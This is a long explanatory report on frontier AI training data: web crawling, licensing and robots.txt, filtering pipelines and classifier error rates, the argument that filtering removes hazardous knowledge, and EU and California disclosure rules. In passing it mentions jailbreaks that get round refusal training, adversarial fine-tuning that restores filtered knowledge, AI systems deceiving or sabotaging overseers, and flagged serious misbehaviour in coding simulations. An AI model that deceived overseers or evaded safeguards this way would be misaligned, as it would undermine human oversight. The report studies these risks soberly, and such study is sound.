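# Training data for frontier AI models: sourcing, licensing and filtering, and the claim that they make models safer

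## How training data are sourced, licensed and filtered, and the safety argument for it

Training data are the text, code, images and other material from which an AI model learns. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, need an enormous amount of data. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes in unusual detail how one model, Beam, was made. Beam learned from 23.8 trillion tokens, which are short chunks of text, often only a few characters long. That is too much text to commission, so developers collect most of it from the web, where it is mixed with copyrighted books, private addresses and, occasionally, text that would help someone make a weapon. Developers seek permission for some material and remove other material, and they present part of this work as a way of making models safer.

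### Two stages of training

In its policy on personal data, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides training into two broad steps. In pretraining, the first and largest, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast corpus. Post-training then shapes how the model answers and acts. People rate its responses, trainers supply example answers, and the developer rewards the behaviour it wants. Some developers add a step in between, such as the "midtraining" in which Reflection AI trained Beam on a further 950 billion tokens, weighted towards science and programming.

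*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers struggle to remove it afterwards. Post-training can teach a model to refuse a question about nerve agents, but the chemical knowledge stays in the model, and a user who gets round the refusal can reach it. This explains the interest in pretraining data filtering, which removes chosen content from the corpus before training starts.

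### Where the data come from

Developers get web text in two main ways. They run their own crawlers, which are programs that collect pages automatically, such as Anthropic's ClaudeBot or OpenAI's GPTBot. They also use public datasets that others have compiled, above all Common Crawl, a free repository of crawled pages. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a document that EU law requires, lists both sources, along with datasets from the code-hosting site GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

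Developers pay for material that they cannot get, or would rather not take, from the open web. Anthropic reports that the training data for Claude Opus 5 include material licensed commercially from rightsholders, private datasets from other suppliers, and physical texts it acquired. It also trains on chats from users who sent feedback or allowed their chats to be used, and on some of its employees' use of internal models.

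Developers also create some data specifically for training. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to produce examples of real office work, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It also used earlier models to generate synthetic data, partly for languages and tasks where human examples are scarce. Synthetic data make it harder to establish what a model has not learned, because the model that generated them may have been trained on unfiltered data.

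Beam's pretraining mixture was 40% non-technical web pages, 35% code, and 24% science, technology and mathematics.

### Licences, opt-outs and robots.txt

A licence is a rightsholder's permission to use a work on stated terms. A publisher may negotiate a paid licence, or a programmer may attach one to code so that anyone can use it on those terms. Reflection AI checked the licences on the source code in its training data and removed files with restrictive terms.

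An opt-out works the other way round: use is open until the owner objects. EU copyright law contains an exception of this kind for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to which they have lawful access for automated analysis unless the rightsholder has reserved the right. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, whose signatories commit to respecting such reservations. (The switch in a chatbot's settings that keeps a user's conversations out of training also goes by the name of opt-out, but it concerns privacy and the terms of service.)

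The most common machine-readable opt-out is robots.txt, a small file in which a website's owner lists what crawlers may not collect. The file is a request and does not block crawlers. It lists rules by crawler name, so a publisher that excludes ClaudeBot does not automatically exclude GPTBot. It also covers a site rather than a work, so a novelist cannot use it to protect a copy that someone else has posted elsewhere. OpenAI also applies the signals for GPTBot to public datasets, where they are available for the domains concerned. In its summary, Anthropic commits ClaudeBot to following robots.txt "where appropriate", which leaves the company some discretion.

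### The filtering pipeline

After establishing which data they may use, developers filter it to select what they train on. They usually start with crude steps that take little compute and end with steps that take much more. Companies arrange the steps differently, and few publish figures.

The easiest step is to exclude whole sources. In a description of its privacy practices, OpenAI (2025) says it excludes sites known for spam, illegal content or harmful material, and sites that compile personal data. For GPT-6 Astra, it also used a US government list of notorious piracy markets as a signal. Casper and colleagues say that blocking risky sites is common but not standardised.

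The next step is deduplication. To find exact copies, the developer computes a hash of each document, a short fingerprint derived from its contents, and keeps one document per fingerprint. This step alone cut Reflection AI's collection from 245 billion web pages to 97 billion. Near-copies take more work to find. Reflection AI's software looks for documents that share many overlapping runs of tokens, then counts the edits needed to turn one into the other. This cut the English and technical part of its web collection from 111 trillion tokens to 52.7 trillion. Deduplication saves computing power. It also reduces memorisation, the retention of training text closely enough to reproduce it, because a model more readily memorises text that is repeated in training. This protection is only partial, since a developer may still train on the deduplicated data more than once. Reflection AI trained on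 its code 2.3 times over on average because good data are scarce.

Quality filtering removes a large share of the collected text. Reflection AI first applied rules about such things as document length, which left 19.5 trillion tokens, and then classifiers, which left 9.7 trillion. A classifier is a program that scores documents for some property so that the developer can drop those on the wrong side of a threshold. Under 7% of the general English web text survived the whole process. These steps selected for quality rather than safety, and they could even favor dangerous material, since a clear paper on how viruses spread would presumably score well. Reflection AI rebuilt its rules to protect technical pages after finding that a standard set would have discarded 80–88% of the tokens in its selected technical web data.

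Developers can detect illegal files that investigators have already identified, chiefly images of child sexual abuse, by comparing the hashes of files in their data with a list kept by a child-protection body. Some types of image hash still match after an image has been resized or slightly altered. The method produces few false positives, but it misses any file not yet on a list. OpenAI says it may use hash-matching, keyword rules and classifiers against illegal content.

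Removing personal data requires judgement, because a phone number may belong to a company's front desk or to a private person. OpenAI built a tool called Privacy Filter that detects and masks names, numbers and addresses while leaving the surrounding text in place. The company says the tool can distinguish a famous scientist's biography from a private individual's contact details.

Most of the safety claims rest on the newest filtering step, which uses classifiers to detect hazardous knowledge. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored every document for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and removed those above a threshold. They used a small language model because running a large one over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data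 filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) scored individual tokens, so that they could remove a dangerous sentence and keep the rest of its document. For the same reduction in unwanted ability, the model lost less ability in related subjects than when whole documents were removed. Reflection AI's Beam had no such step. Its safety filtering covered duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and the company leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future models.

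### How often a classifier errs

Three numbers describe a classifier's mistakes. *Recall* is the share of hazardous documents that it removes. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless documents that it removes. *Precision* is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. A developer can report an excellent figure for one of these while another is poor.

Suppose that a corpus holds 10 billion documents, of which 1 in 10,000 is hazardous, and that a classifier has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

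| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmless | 99,990,000 | 9,899,010,000 | 9,999,000,000 |
| All | 100,940,000 | 9,899,060,000 | 10,000,000,000 |

The classifier misses 50,000 hazardous documents and removes about 100 million harmless ones. Only 950,000 of the 100,940,000 documents it removes are hazardous, a precision of 0.94%. Losing 1% of a corpus would be bearable if the loss were random, but it falls mainly on ordinary biology and chemistry, the harmless documents that look most like weapons research.

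Filters have low precision mainly when their target is rare. Reflection AI has a filter that catches pages on which its scanning software got stuck repeating text. The filter's recall is 92%, its false-positive rate on clean pages is 0.06% and its precision is 89.5%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, a filter for something that occurs once in 10,000 documents would have a precision of about 13%.

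Lowering the threshold raises recall but also removes more harmless text. Adding a second classifier to re-examine whatever the first one flagged lowers recall and removes less harmless text. If both classifiers had the error rates in the example and erred independently, which they rarely do, the second pass would raise precision from under 1% to 47%, but the number of hazardous documents left in the corpus would almost double, to 97,500.

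Recall is also hard to measure, because a random sample of 10,000 documents would contain only about one hazardous example. Reflection AI dealt with this problem for its garbled pages by oversampling likely failures and then reweighting the results to correct for the oversampling. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they had language models write harmful and harmless ones. Their error rates therefore describe synthetic text and may not carry over to the real web. No one knows how many missed documents are too many, either. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models, which tend to learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering.

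### Three reasons to call filtering a safety measure

Developers and researchers use the word "safety" here for three separate aims.

One aim of filtering is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. *Deep Ignorance*, the research group EleutherAI's account of its filtering experiments, argues that a model without the knowledge to make a bomb is little use to a bomber, even if it never refuses a request. Refusal training can fail when a user finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round it, but a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge the model lacks.

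Another safety argument concerns disposition, meaning how a model tends to behave regardless of what it knows. *Safety Pretraining* assumes that unsafe patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them in pretraining, so it proposes building good conduct into the data by filtering, rewriting unsafe pages and adding examples of refusal. Chen and colleagues suggest removing papers that describe how an AI system could deceive or sabotage its overseers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the model's better alignment partly to the composition of its pretraining data.

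The last is the protection of people who appear in the data. OpenAI writes of Privacy Filter, "Protecting people's privacy is core to building safe and trustworthy AI." The potential victim is someone whose address or photograph is in the corpus. Success means that the model does not reveal it, but a model that never reveals such data could still explain how to culture anthrax.

Legal compliance is separate from all three. Respecting every robots.txt file doesn't show whether a developer's model can help make a weapon. A developer could license every page of a corpus full of pathogen research and still train a model with hazardous knowledge. Removing every hazardous sentence from a library of pirated books would also leave the copyright problem in place. Legality and safety do overlap in places, most obviously with images of child abuse, which are illegal to hold and whose removal protects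 the children in them.

### The filtering argument

The case for ignorance as a safeguard has the most evidence behind it, and it depends on five premises:

1. The filter finds the harmful content.
2. A model trained without that content lacks the harmful ability.
3. Nobody can cheaply restore the ability by further training.
4. The model cannot get the same knowledge from its prompt or from search tools.
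5. Useful abilities survive.

If all five hold, the model gives less help to people who want to do harm, at little cost to everybody else.

Evidence for premise 1 would be the filter's recall and precision on real documents from the corpus, labelled by people who did not build the filter, and the amount of data it removed. *Beyond Data Filtering (2025)* cites labelling errors as justification for a different technique, which confines the unwanted knowledge to one part of the network during training and then deletes that part.

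Testing premise 2 requires a controlled comparison, in which a developer trains two models from scratch, identical except for the filter, and gives both a test of hazardous knowledge. The usual test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks, where guessing scores 25%. A fall towards 25% is good evidence that the filter reduced the model's knowledge, but weaker evidence that it reduced the model's ability, because making a weapon takes more than choosing between given answers. Rathi and Radford also had their models answer questions in free text, but about medicine, because models of the size they could train show too little dangerous ability to measure.

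Either of premises 1 and 2 can hold without the other. The 50,000 documents that the filter misses in the worked example may be too few for a model to learn anything from, in which case premise 2 holds despite an imperfect filter. Even with a perfect filter, a model may still piece the knowledge together from harmless chemistry, a possibility that Casper and colleagues list as an open question.

Researchers test premise 3 through adversarial fine-tuning. Acting as the attacker, they train the filtered model further on hazardous text and measure how much it needs to match an unfiltered one. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) counts the tokens of medical text required. The premise concerns attackers with limited resources. EleutherAI expects no filter to withstand unlimited good data, and aims to stop attackers who have little. The premise matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can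 download and alter their parameters.

EleutherAI tests premise 4 by asking a model the same questions with and without the relevant scientific abstract in the prompt. This looks like the hardest premise to defend for any model with web access, because the pages a developer removed from its corpus are still on the web. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework (2026)* ranks filtering among the most durable defences available, but notes that it does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it. A company that runs its own model can restrict what its search tool returns, but nobody can do this once the weights are public. If premise 4 fails, the argument still supports the weaker conclusion that the model gives less help to people who cannot find the right documents themselves.

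Checking Premise 5 requires ordinary tests of reasoning, coding and general knowledge, plus closer attention to subjects related to the hazardous one. Chen and colleagues check natural science for this reason, and Rathi and Radford, who remove medicine, check biology. In cybersecurity, the hazardous and useful skills may be inseparable, since attackers and defenders find flaws in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)*, an expert assessment, states that filtering works against some undesired capabilities, but lists cost, filtering errors and damage to the dataset's quality among its difficulties.

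The other two aims need separate evidence. Tests of disposition would measure how often the model deceives or causes harm, and tests of privacy would measure how much personal information it reveals.

### Promises, descriptions and measured effects

When a company makes a promise about its training data, outsiders can hold the company to it. Companies that sign the Code of Practice make such a promise about copyright. Promises about hazardous knowledge are harder to find. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compares the safety policies of twelve companies and identifies nine recurring elements, including limits on dangerous capability, protection of model weights and conditions for halting development. Filtering of training data is not one of the nine.

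Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) with Claude Opus 5 that describes the model's training, tests and safeguards. It mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification" but does not specify what the classification looked for. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra covers the data and their filtering in one sentence, and the only purpose it names is to reduce personal information. OpenAI's card for the earlier GPT-5.6 also lists safety classifiers. EleutherAI complained in 2025 that no developer claiming to filter for safety had disclosed its method, the amount removed or the effect on the model.

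Measuring the effect of filtering requires comparing a filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one, as Chen and colleagues did for weapons knowledge and EleutherAI did for biology. Reflection AI's token counts measure how much data its filters removed, but not how the removal affected Beam. The company also reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. However, Beam also had extensive safety post-training, and without an unfiltered version for comparison, nobody can tell how much, if anything, filtering contributed to that figure.

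## Europe's required training-data summary and OpenAI's entry for GPT-6 Astra

Much of what outsiders know about the training data for Claude and the GPT models comes from a form EU law requires companies to fill in. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every company that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many different tasks. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra is dated 2 September 2026, the day before the company released the model.

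### The duty and the form

As Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, the summary's purpose under the Act's preamble is to help people with legitimate interests enforce their rights. Under the preamble, the summary should also be comprehensive in scope without going into technical depth. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the duty mentions copyright, data protection, consumer protection, non-discrimination and freedom of science. It does not mention keeping weapons knowledge out of models, and the form has no field for this.

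The European Commission published its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began. Companies must use this template. Its first part covers the company, the model and the amount of each type of content, in broad bands. The second covers the sources, from public datasets to synthetic data. The third covers respect for copyright reservations and the removal of illegal content.

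For crawled pages, a company must name its crawlers, give the dates of collection and list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by volume of content. Small companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. This list may be the most revealing item on the form, because owners of large websites could look for their site on it. The list's scope caused confusion, according to MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*.

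Companies must publish a summary by the day they release a model. This applies to models released from 2 August 2025 onwards, including free and open-source ones. For older models, companies have until 2 August 2027, and they may leave gaps if they explain why they cannot recover the information. If a company trains a model further on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data require a material change to it. A company that modifies somebody else's model reports only the data it used for the modification.

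On 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained the power to enforce the duty. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A neighbouring provision, Article 53(1)(c), requires a copyright policy. In a document that the European Parliament (2026) published, the Commission explains that the policy must in particular identify and respect the reservations that rightsholders make under the EU's exception for text and data mining. The copyright chapter of the Code of Practice, which the Commission released in July 2025, turns this duty into five commitments. Signatories agree to:

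- keep a copyright policy and apply it
- crawl only content to which they have lawful access, without getting round paywalls, and avoid sites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent infringers
- obey robots.txt and other recognised machine-readable reservations
- take steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works
- give rightsholders a contact point for complaints

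Signing the Code is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. In March 2025 Fortune (2025) reported a statement from major copyright holders that the third draft "sets the bar so low as to provide no meaningful assistance". Some details were still unsettled after the final text came out, and in December 2025 the Commission opened a consultation on the technical protocols owners can use to reserve their rights, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Launches Consultations on the EU AI Act’s Copyright Provisions*.

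### OpenAI's answers, part by part

OpenAI selected the top size band for all four types of content in GPT-6 Astra's training data: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than 1 billion images, and more than 1 million hours each of audio and video, some of it in the form of transcripts or captions. The top bands have no upper limit, so Reflection AI's Beam, with 23.8 trillion tokens, would share a band with a model trained on ten times as much. The European think tank Open Future complained in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the AI Office had settled for approximate ranges instead of the exact figures the think tank had proposed.

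OpenAI names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, and describes the rest as broad text and image datasets from public repositories, online platforms and specialised websites. It does not specify which releases of Common Crawl it used. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, objects to this omission, which is common among developers. Common Crawl publishes dated releases, so anyone who knew which ones a developer used could look up the pages in them.

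OpenAI ticked "Other" on the form's yes-or-no question about commercial licences from rightsholders. It explains that it enters into broad partnerships, which may include the right to show a partner's content in its products, access to non-public material such as archives, or both. It adds that it "does not pursue partnerships solely for access to publicly available data". The answer is consistent with a legal position that public web pages need no licence, though OpenAI does not state that position. OpenAI also obtained private datasets from other suppliers, which it does not name.

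OpenAI says GPTBot is designed to respect robots.txt and is not designed to get round paywalls or captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The form cannot establish whether crawlers obey opt-outs in practice. OpenAI gives the collection period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but it was founded in 2015 and announced GPTBot in 2023. Somebody else must therefore have collected the earliest pages, unless the dates refer to when the pages went online. Website owners could not opt out of GPTBot by name before it existed.

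In the part of the form for listing the most relevant domains, OpenAI gives types of website, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals", but no domain names. A publisher therefore cannot tell from the entry whether OpenAI crawled its site.

OpenAI applied the US list of piracy markets to its own crawl and to the public datasets. It does not say whether it always excludes listed sites. The Code refers to sites that European courts and authorities recognise as infringing, but OpenAI mentions no European list.

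OpenAI answered "No" when asked whether it trained GPT-6 Astra on users' conversations with that model, and "Yes" when asked about user data from its other products. It "may use" what individuals type into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. The entry does not include the number of conversations used.

OpenAI is more specific about synthetic data. It names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources and says it also used specialised internal models and third-party models, which it does not name. Some of these models generated examples for safety training.

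The last substantive field concerns illegal content. OpenAI introduces its list of four techniques with the words "may include", so the answer would be accurate even if it had used only one of them on this model. The field covers little hazardous knowledge, because most papers on dangerous pathogens are legal to publish.

| Item in OpenAI's summary | Kind of statement |
|---|---|
| Signature of the Code of Practice | Promise |
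| GPTBot's design: respects robots.txt, does not get round paywalls | Description of a design, which the Code signature backs with a promise |
| Size bands, Common Crawl, private datasets | Description |
| "Other" for licensing | Description of what partnerships may contain |
| Piracy list as a signal for removing sites | Description |
| ChatGPT and Codex conversations that OpenAI "may use" | Description of what OpenAI permits itself |
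| Synthetic data from three named GPT models | Description |
| Data "filtered for quality and safety" | Description, without criteria or amounts |
| Measures against illegal content that "may include" four techniques | Description of options |

OpenAI reports no measured effects in the summary. It repeats the phrase about quality and safety for several kinds of data, but doesn't give a figure for how much the safety filter removed or compare the model with one trained without that filter.

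The system card has only one sentence on data, which gives far less information about where the data came from than the EU form does. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and credits the improvement partly to the pretraining data. As evidence of the improvement, it reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The simulation measured the whole model, and OpenAI also changed how it graded behaviour during reinforcement learning, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the grading.

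### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) is plainer in places. Anthropic answered "Yes" to the question about commercial licences and to both questions about user data. The summary dates ClaudeBot's collection from March 2024 to July 2026, which is consistent with when the crawler operated. It reports no audio or video.

In other places Anthropic discloses less than OpenAI. OpenAI named the models that generated its synthetic data, while Anthropic listed only types of model, such as "large language models". Anthropic says the domains it crawled include mathematics sites, document-sharing sites and addresses ending in .com, .org and .net. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that it had scraped users' comments, and the AI Accountability Lab observes that nobody can tell from such a summary whether Reddit was among the domains. Anthropic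 also reports using "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" against illegal content, which is a firmer statement than OpenAI's "may include" but no easier to check.

In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes the filtering for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in nearly the same sentence it used in the system card for Opus 5, so readers can't tell from these descriptions whether the filtering changed between models.

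Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro describes the training data in a single sentence, which Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reproduces. The sentence lists public datasets, crawled data, commercially licensed data, user data, other data that Google acquired or produced in the course of its business, and synthetic data. These categories almost exactly match the headings of the EU template, but the sentence gives none of the details that belong under them. Google has since published a separate EU summary, which the AI Accountability Lab criticised in August 2026 for covering whole families of models in one document.

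The form ends with an optional box for other information about data processing, where a developer could report removing weapons research from its corpus. OpenAI and Anthropic both left the box empty for these models. This is weak evidence about whether they removed such research, since the box is optional and Anthropic's researchers have published an experiment with this kind of filter. But with the box empty, the EU summaries don't support even the first premise of the filtering argument, that a filter finds the harmful content.

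### Safety frameworks and hazardous knowledge

A commitment to remove hazardous knowledge would fit better in a company's safety framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and which safeguards those abilities trigger. METR did not find data filtering among the common elements of twelve such policies, although an individual company could still have made the commitment. The Code of Practice has a separate chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models, which lists training-data filtering as an example of a suitable measure, but signatories may choose other measures.

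Recent safety reporting from both companies emphasises other measures. Anthropic treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as able to give significant help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make known chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards it names are automated filters that screen conversations between users and the model to detect and block attempts to get such help. These filters do not change what the model knows. If Anthropic also removed weapons documents from the training data, it was not confident enough in the result to treat the model as harmless.

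OpenAI classifies GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI's overview of its safeguards lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved versions of the model, monitoring, and training against jailbreaks. None of these relies on keeping the model ignorant of hacking, which a developer could hardly do if it wanted a strong programming model.

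### How the AI Accountability Lab grades the summaries

The AI Accountability Lab gives each summary two grades, one for transparency (how fully the company supplied the information the form requires) and one for usefulness (how far somebody could act on that information). According to the lab's *Methodology*, the grades are based on 242 questions about the document and its fields. The lab weighted each question from 1 to 25 according to how much the information matters. A score of 95% or more earns an A+, 60% a C+, 50% a C and 40% a D+, which the lab labels "Inadequate".

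The lab assumes that what a company writes is correct unless the summary contradicts itself or other evidence emerges later. An A+ therefore means that a company filled in the form fully and clearly, not that anyone inspected the data. The scoring weights are also a matter of judgement, and the lab favours fuller disclosure. However, its criticisms are easy to check against the documents, and the OpenAI and Anthropic entries are indeed missing domain names.

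The grades below come from the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* as it stood in early December 2026.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
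| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

All six of OpenAI's graded summaries received the same two grades, C+ and D+. The lab has graded 64 summaries, and eleven received B+ or better for usefulness. Of those eleven, only Adobe's entry for its Firefly image generator comes from a large technology company. The others come mostly from small developers that train on open or licensed material.

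The template is workable, since developers with a tiny fraction of OpenAI's staff have completed it well. Their example doesn't show that OpenAI could do the same with as little risk, because a developer that uses only permitted text has little to fear from listing it.

The number of summaries has grown quickly. An exhaustive search by Blankvoort and colleagues found five by 12 January 2026. The largest developers had published none by then, although OpenAI had released GPT-5 only five days after the duty began. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) still found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. The lab had found 39 by 7 August, five days into enforcement, and 80 by early December, 16 of which were awaiting grades. The timing suggests that the prospect of fines led developers to publish when the duty alone had not.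 Chinese developers started later. In August the lab knew of a summary from only one of them, MiniMax, but the December list also includes ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

The lab's list of models without a summary also grew, from 20 in August to 46 in December. It includes Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, so companies that publish summaries for some models lack them for others. The figure is preliminary and does not mean there were 46 breaches. The lab acknowledges, for example, that OpenAI might not owe a separate summary for GPT-5.6 Sol if that model derives from GPT-5.6 Luna, which has one. The lab may also have missed some summaries, since its members had to search for many of them by hand and found OpenAI's on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

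### Enforcement since August 2026

In the last week of August 2026, the Commission used its new powers for the first time, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name these companies but told Euractiv that they had not published the training-data form or had not answered earlier informal questions about copyright.

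On that account, the copyright requests went mainly to companies that had stayed silent, and a company that had published a vague summary and answered its emails might not have received one. Companies must answer a formal request. If a company does not, the Commission can repeat the request and then fine the company for failing to respond. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or order specific changes, and fines for breaking the rules themselves come last. The regulation that governs these proceedings, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, took effect on 10 August 2026 and gives companies the right to see the file and reply to preliminary findings.

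No fine or formal finding over a training-data summary had become public by early December 2026, and the AI Accountability Lab said the AI Office was still investigating. People who work with AI developers can also report violations to the Office confidentially, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These reports could matter more than the form itself for checking accuracy, because outsiders can notice a missing domain list but can't detect a false description without access to the corpus.

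### The case for secrecy

Developers used to disclose more. OpenAI published the exact composition of GPT-3's training data but released no such information for GPT-4, according to Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024). In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models as its reasons for withholding details of the dataset and much else. Legal exposure may be another motive, though companies seldom cite it.

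The competitive argument has some official support, since the European Commission designed the template to protect trade secrets and requires less detail about some sources than about others. xAI has challenged a similar disclosure law in California, arguing in part that it exposes trade secrets. Open Future replies that all the major developers pretrain on more or less the same public data, so complete summaries would list almost identical domains and reveal nothing valuable.

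That reply is a prediction that nobody can test until at least two large developers publish their lists. It is plausible for the open web, where OpenAI and Anthropic both use Common Crawl. It is less convincing for licensed archives, commissioned examples and synthetic data, on which companies spend money in order to differ from each other. But the template requires little detail about those sources and the most about crawled pages, where the trade-secret argument is weakest. The Commission had also already weighed confidentiality when it decided to require the domain list.

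Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that copyright lawsuits have given developers an incentive to be opaque. With a list of scraped domains, thousands of publishers would know whom to sue. Fear of lawsuits is probably a stronger motive for opacity than competition, but it doesn't justify opacity under the Act, because the summary exists to help rightsholders enforce their rights.

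A case before the EU's Court of Justice shows how a defendant can benefit from not disclosing its training data. Like Company, a press publisher, sued Google in Hungary over the Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court referred questions that included whether training on protected works is lawful. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), which advises the Court but does not bind it, treats the questions about training as hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. A list of crawled domains is the kind of evidence that Like Company lacked. The Commission had told the European Parliament that it expected this case to settle how the exception for text and data mining applies, but the case may not do so if the Court follows Szpunar on admissibility.

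Safety is a good reason to withhold some details of a filter. For example, a list of the documents a developer removed because they could help someone build a weapon would show that person what to read. But the EU form does not require such a list, and it is hard to see how the name of a news site or the date of a Common Crawl release would help anybody build a weapon. A developer could also publish the filter's recall and the share of the corpus it removed without identifying any documents. Withholding those figures is itself bad for safety, because outsiders then can't judge whether "filtered for quality and safety" means a serious effort or a list of banned words.

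Orr doubts that longer lists would help much. He calls companies' disclosures so far "transparency theater", a phrase he borrows from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, and argues that knowing what is in a dataset does not explain why it is there. For instance, nobody outside the companies knows how their crawlers choose which pages to visit, and research on crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. His objection is especially strong for safety filtering, because a complete list of domains would not include the important facts about a filter, which are its target, threshold and errors.

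The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. That edition also changed some criteria and added less open companies, so the fall overstates how much any one developer's openness declined. Orr reports that the 2025 edition found the composition of training data to be among the most opaque subjects. It came out before OpenAI, Google or xAI had published a summary under the AI Act, so it cannot show whether enforcement has begun to reverse the trend.

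## California's disclosure law and xAI's lawsuit against it

Since 1 January 2026, California has also required developers to publish a summary of their training data. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), or AB 2013, covers much of the same ground as the European template, but it prescribes no form and sets no minimum level of detail. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, is suing to stop the state from enforcing it. (Elon Musk folded xAI into SpaceX in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July, according to KQED, but the case keeps the old name.)

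### What AB 2013 requires

The act applies to anyone who makes a generative AI system for the public, or substantially modifies one, and offers it to Californians. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may therefore have to post its own summary. The act has no general exception for small companies, free services or open-weight models, and it covers systems released since 1 January 2022. Developers must post the summary on their websites before each new release or substantial modification.

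The summary must cover twelve topics:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets further the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, which may be a general range
4. the types of data points
5. whether the data include anything under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning facts about groups of consumers with identities removed
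9. whether the developer cleaned or otherwise modified the data, and for what purpose
10. the period of collection
11. the dates on which the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

The act does not define "data point", so a developer may presumably count tokens, documents or images. It exempts systems meant solely for security and integrity, systems meant solely for operating aircraft in US airspace, and defence systems that only federal bodies can use.

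Earlier drafts of AB 2013 required more disclosure than the final law. In April 2024, the bill required a separate description of each dataset, with sample values (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 2013 (Irwin)*, 2024). By June, it required only a "high-level summary" of the datasets (Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 2013 (Irwin)*, 2024). Both drafts required "a description of any cleaning", but the final text requires developers to state only "whether there was any cleaning" and its purpose. A developer can therefore comply without describing its safety filter.

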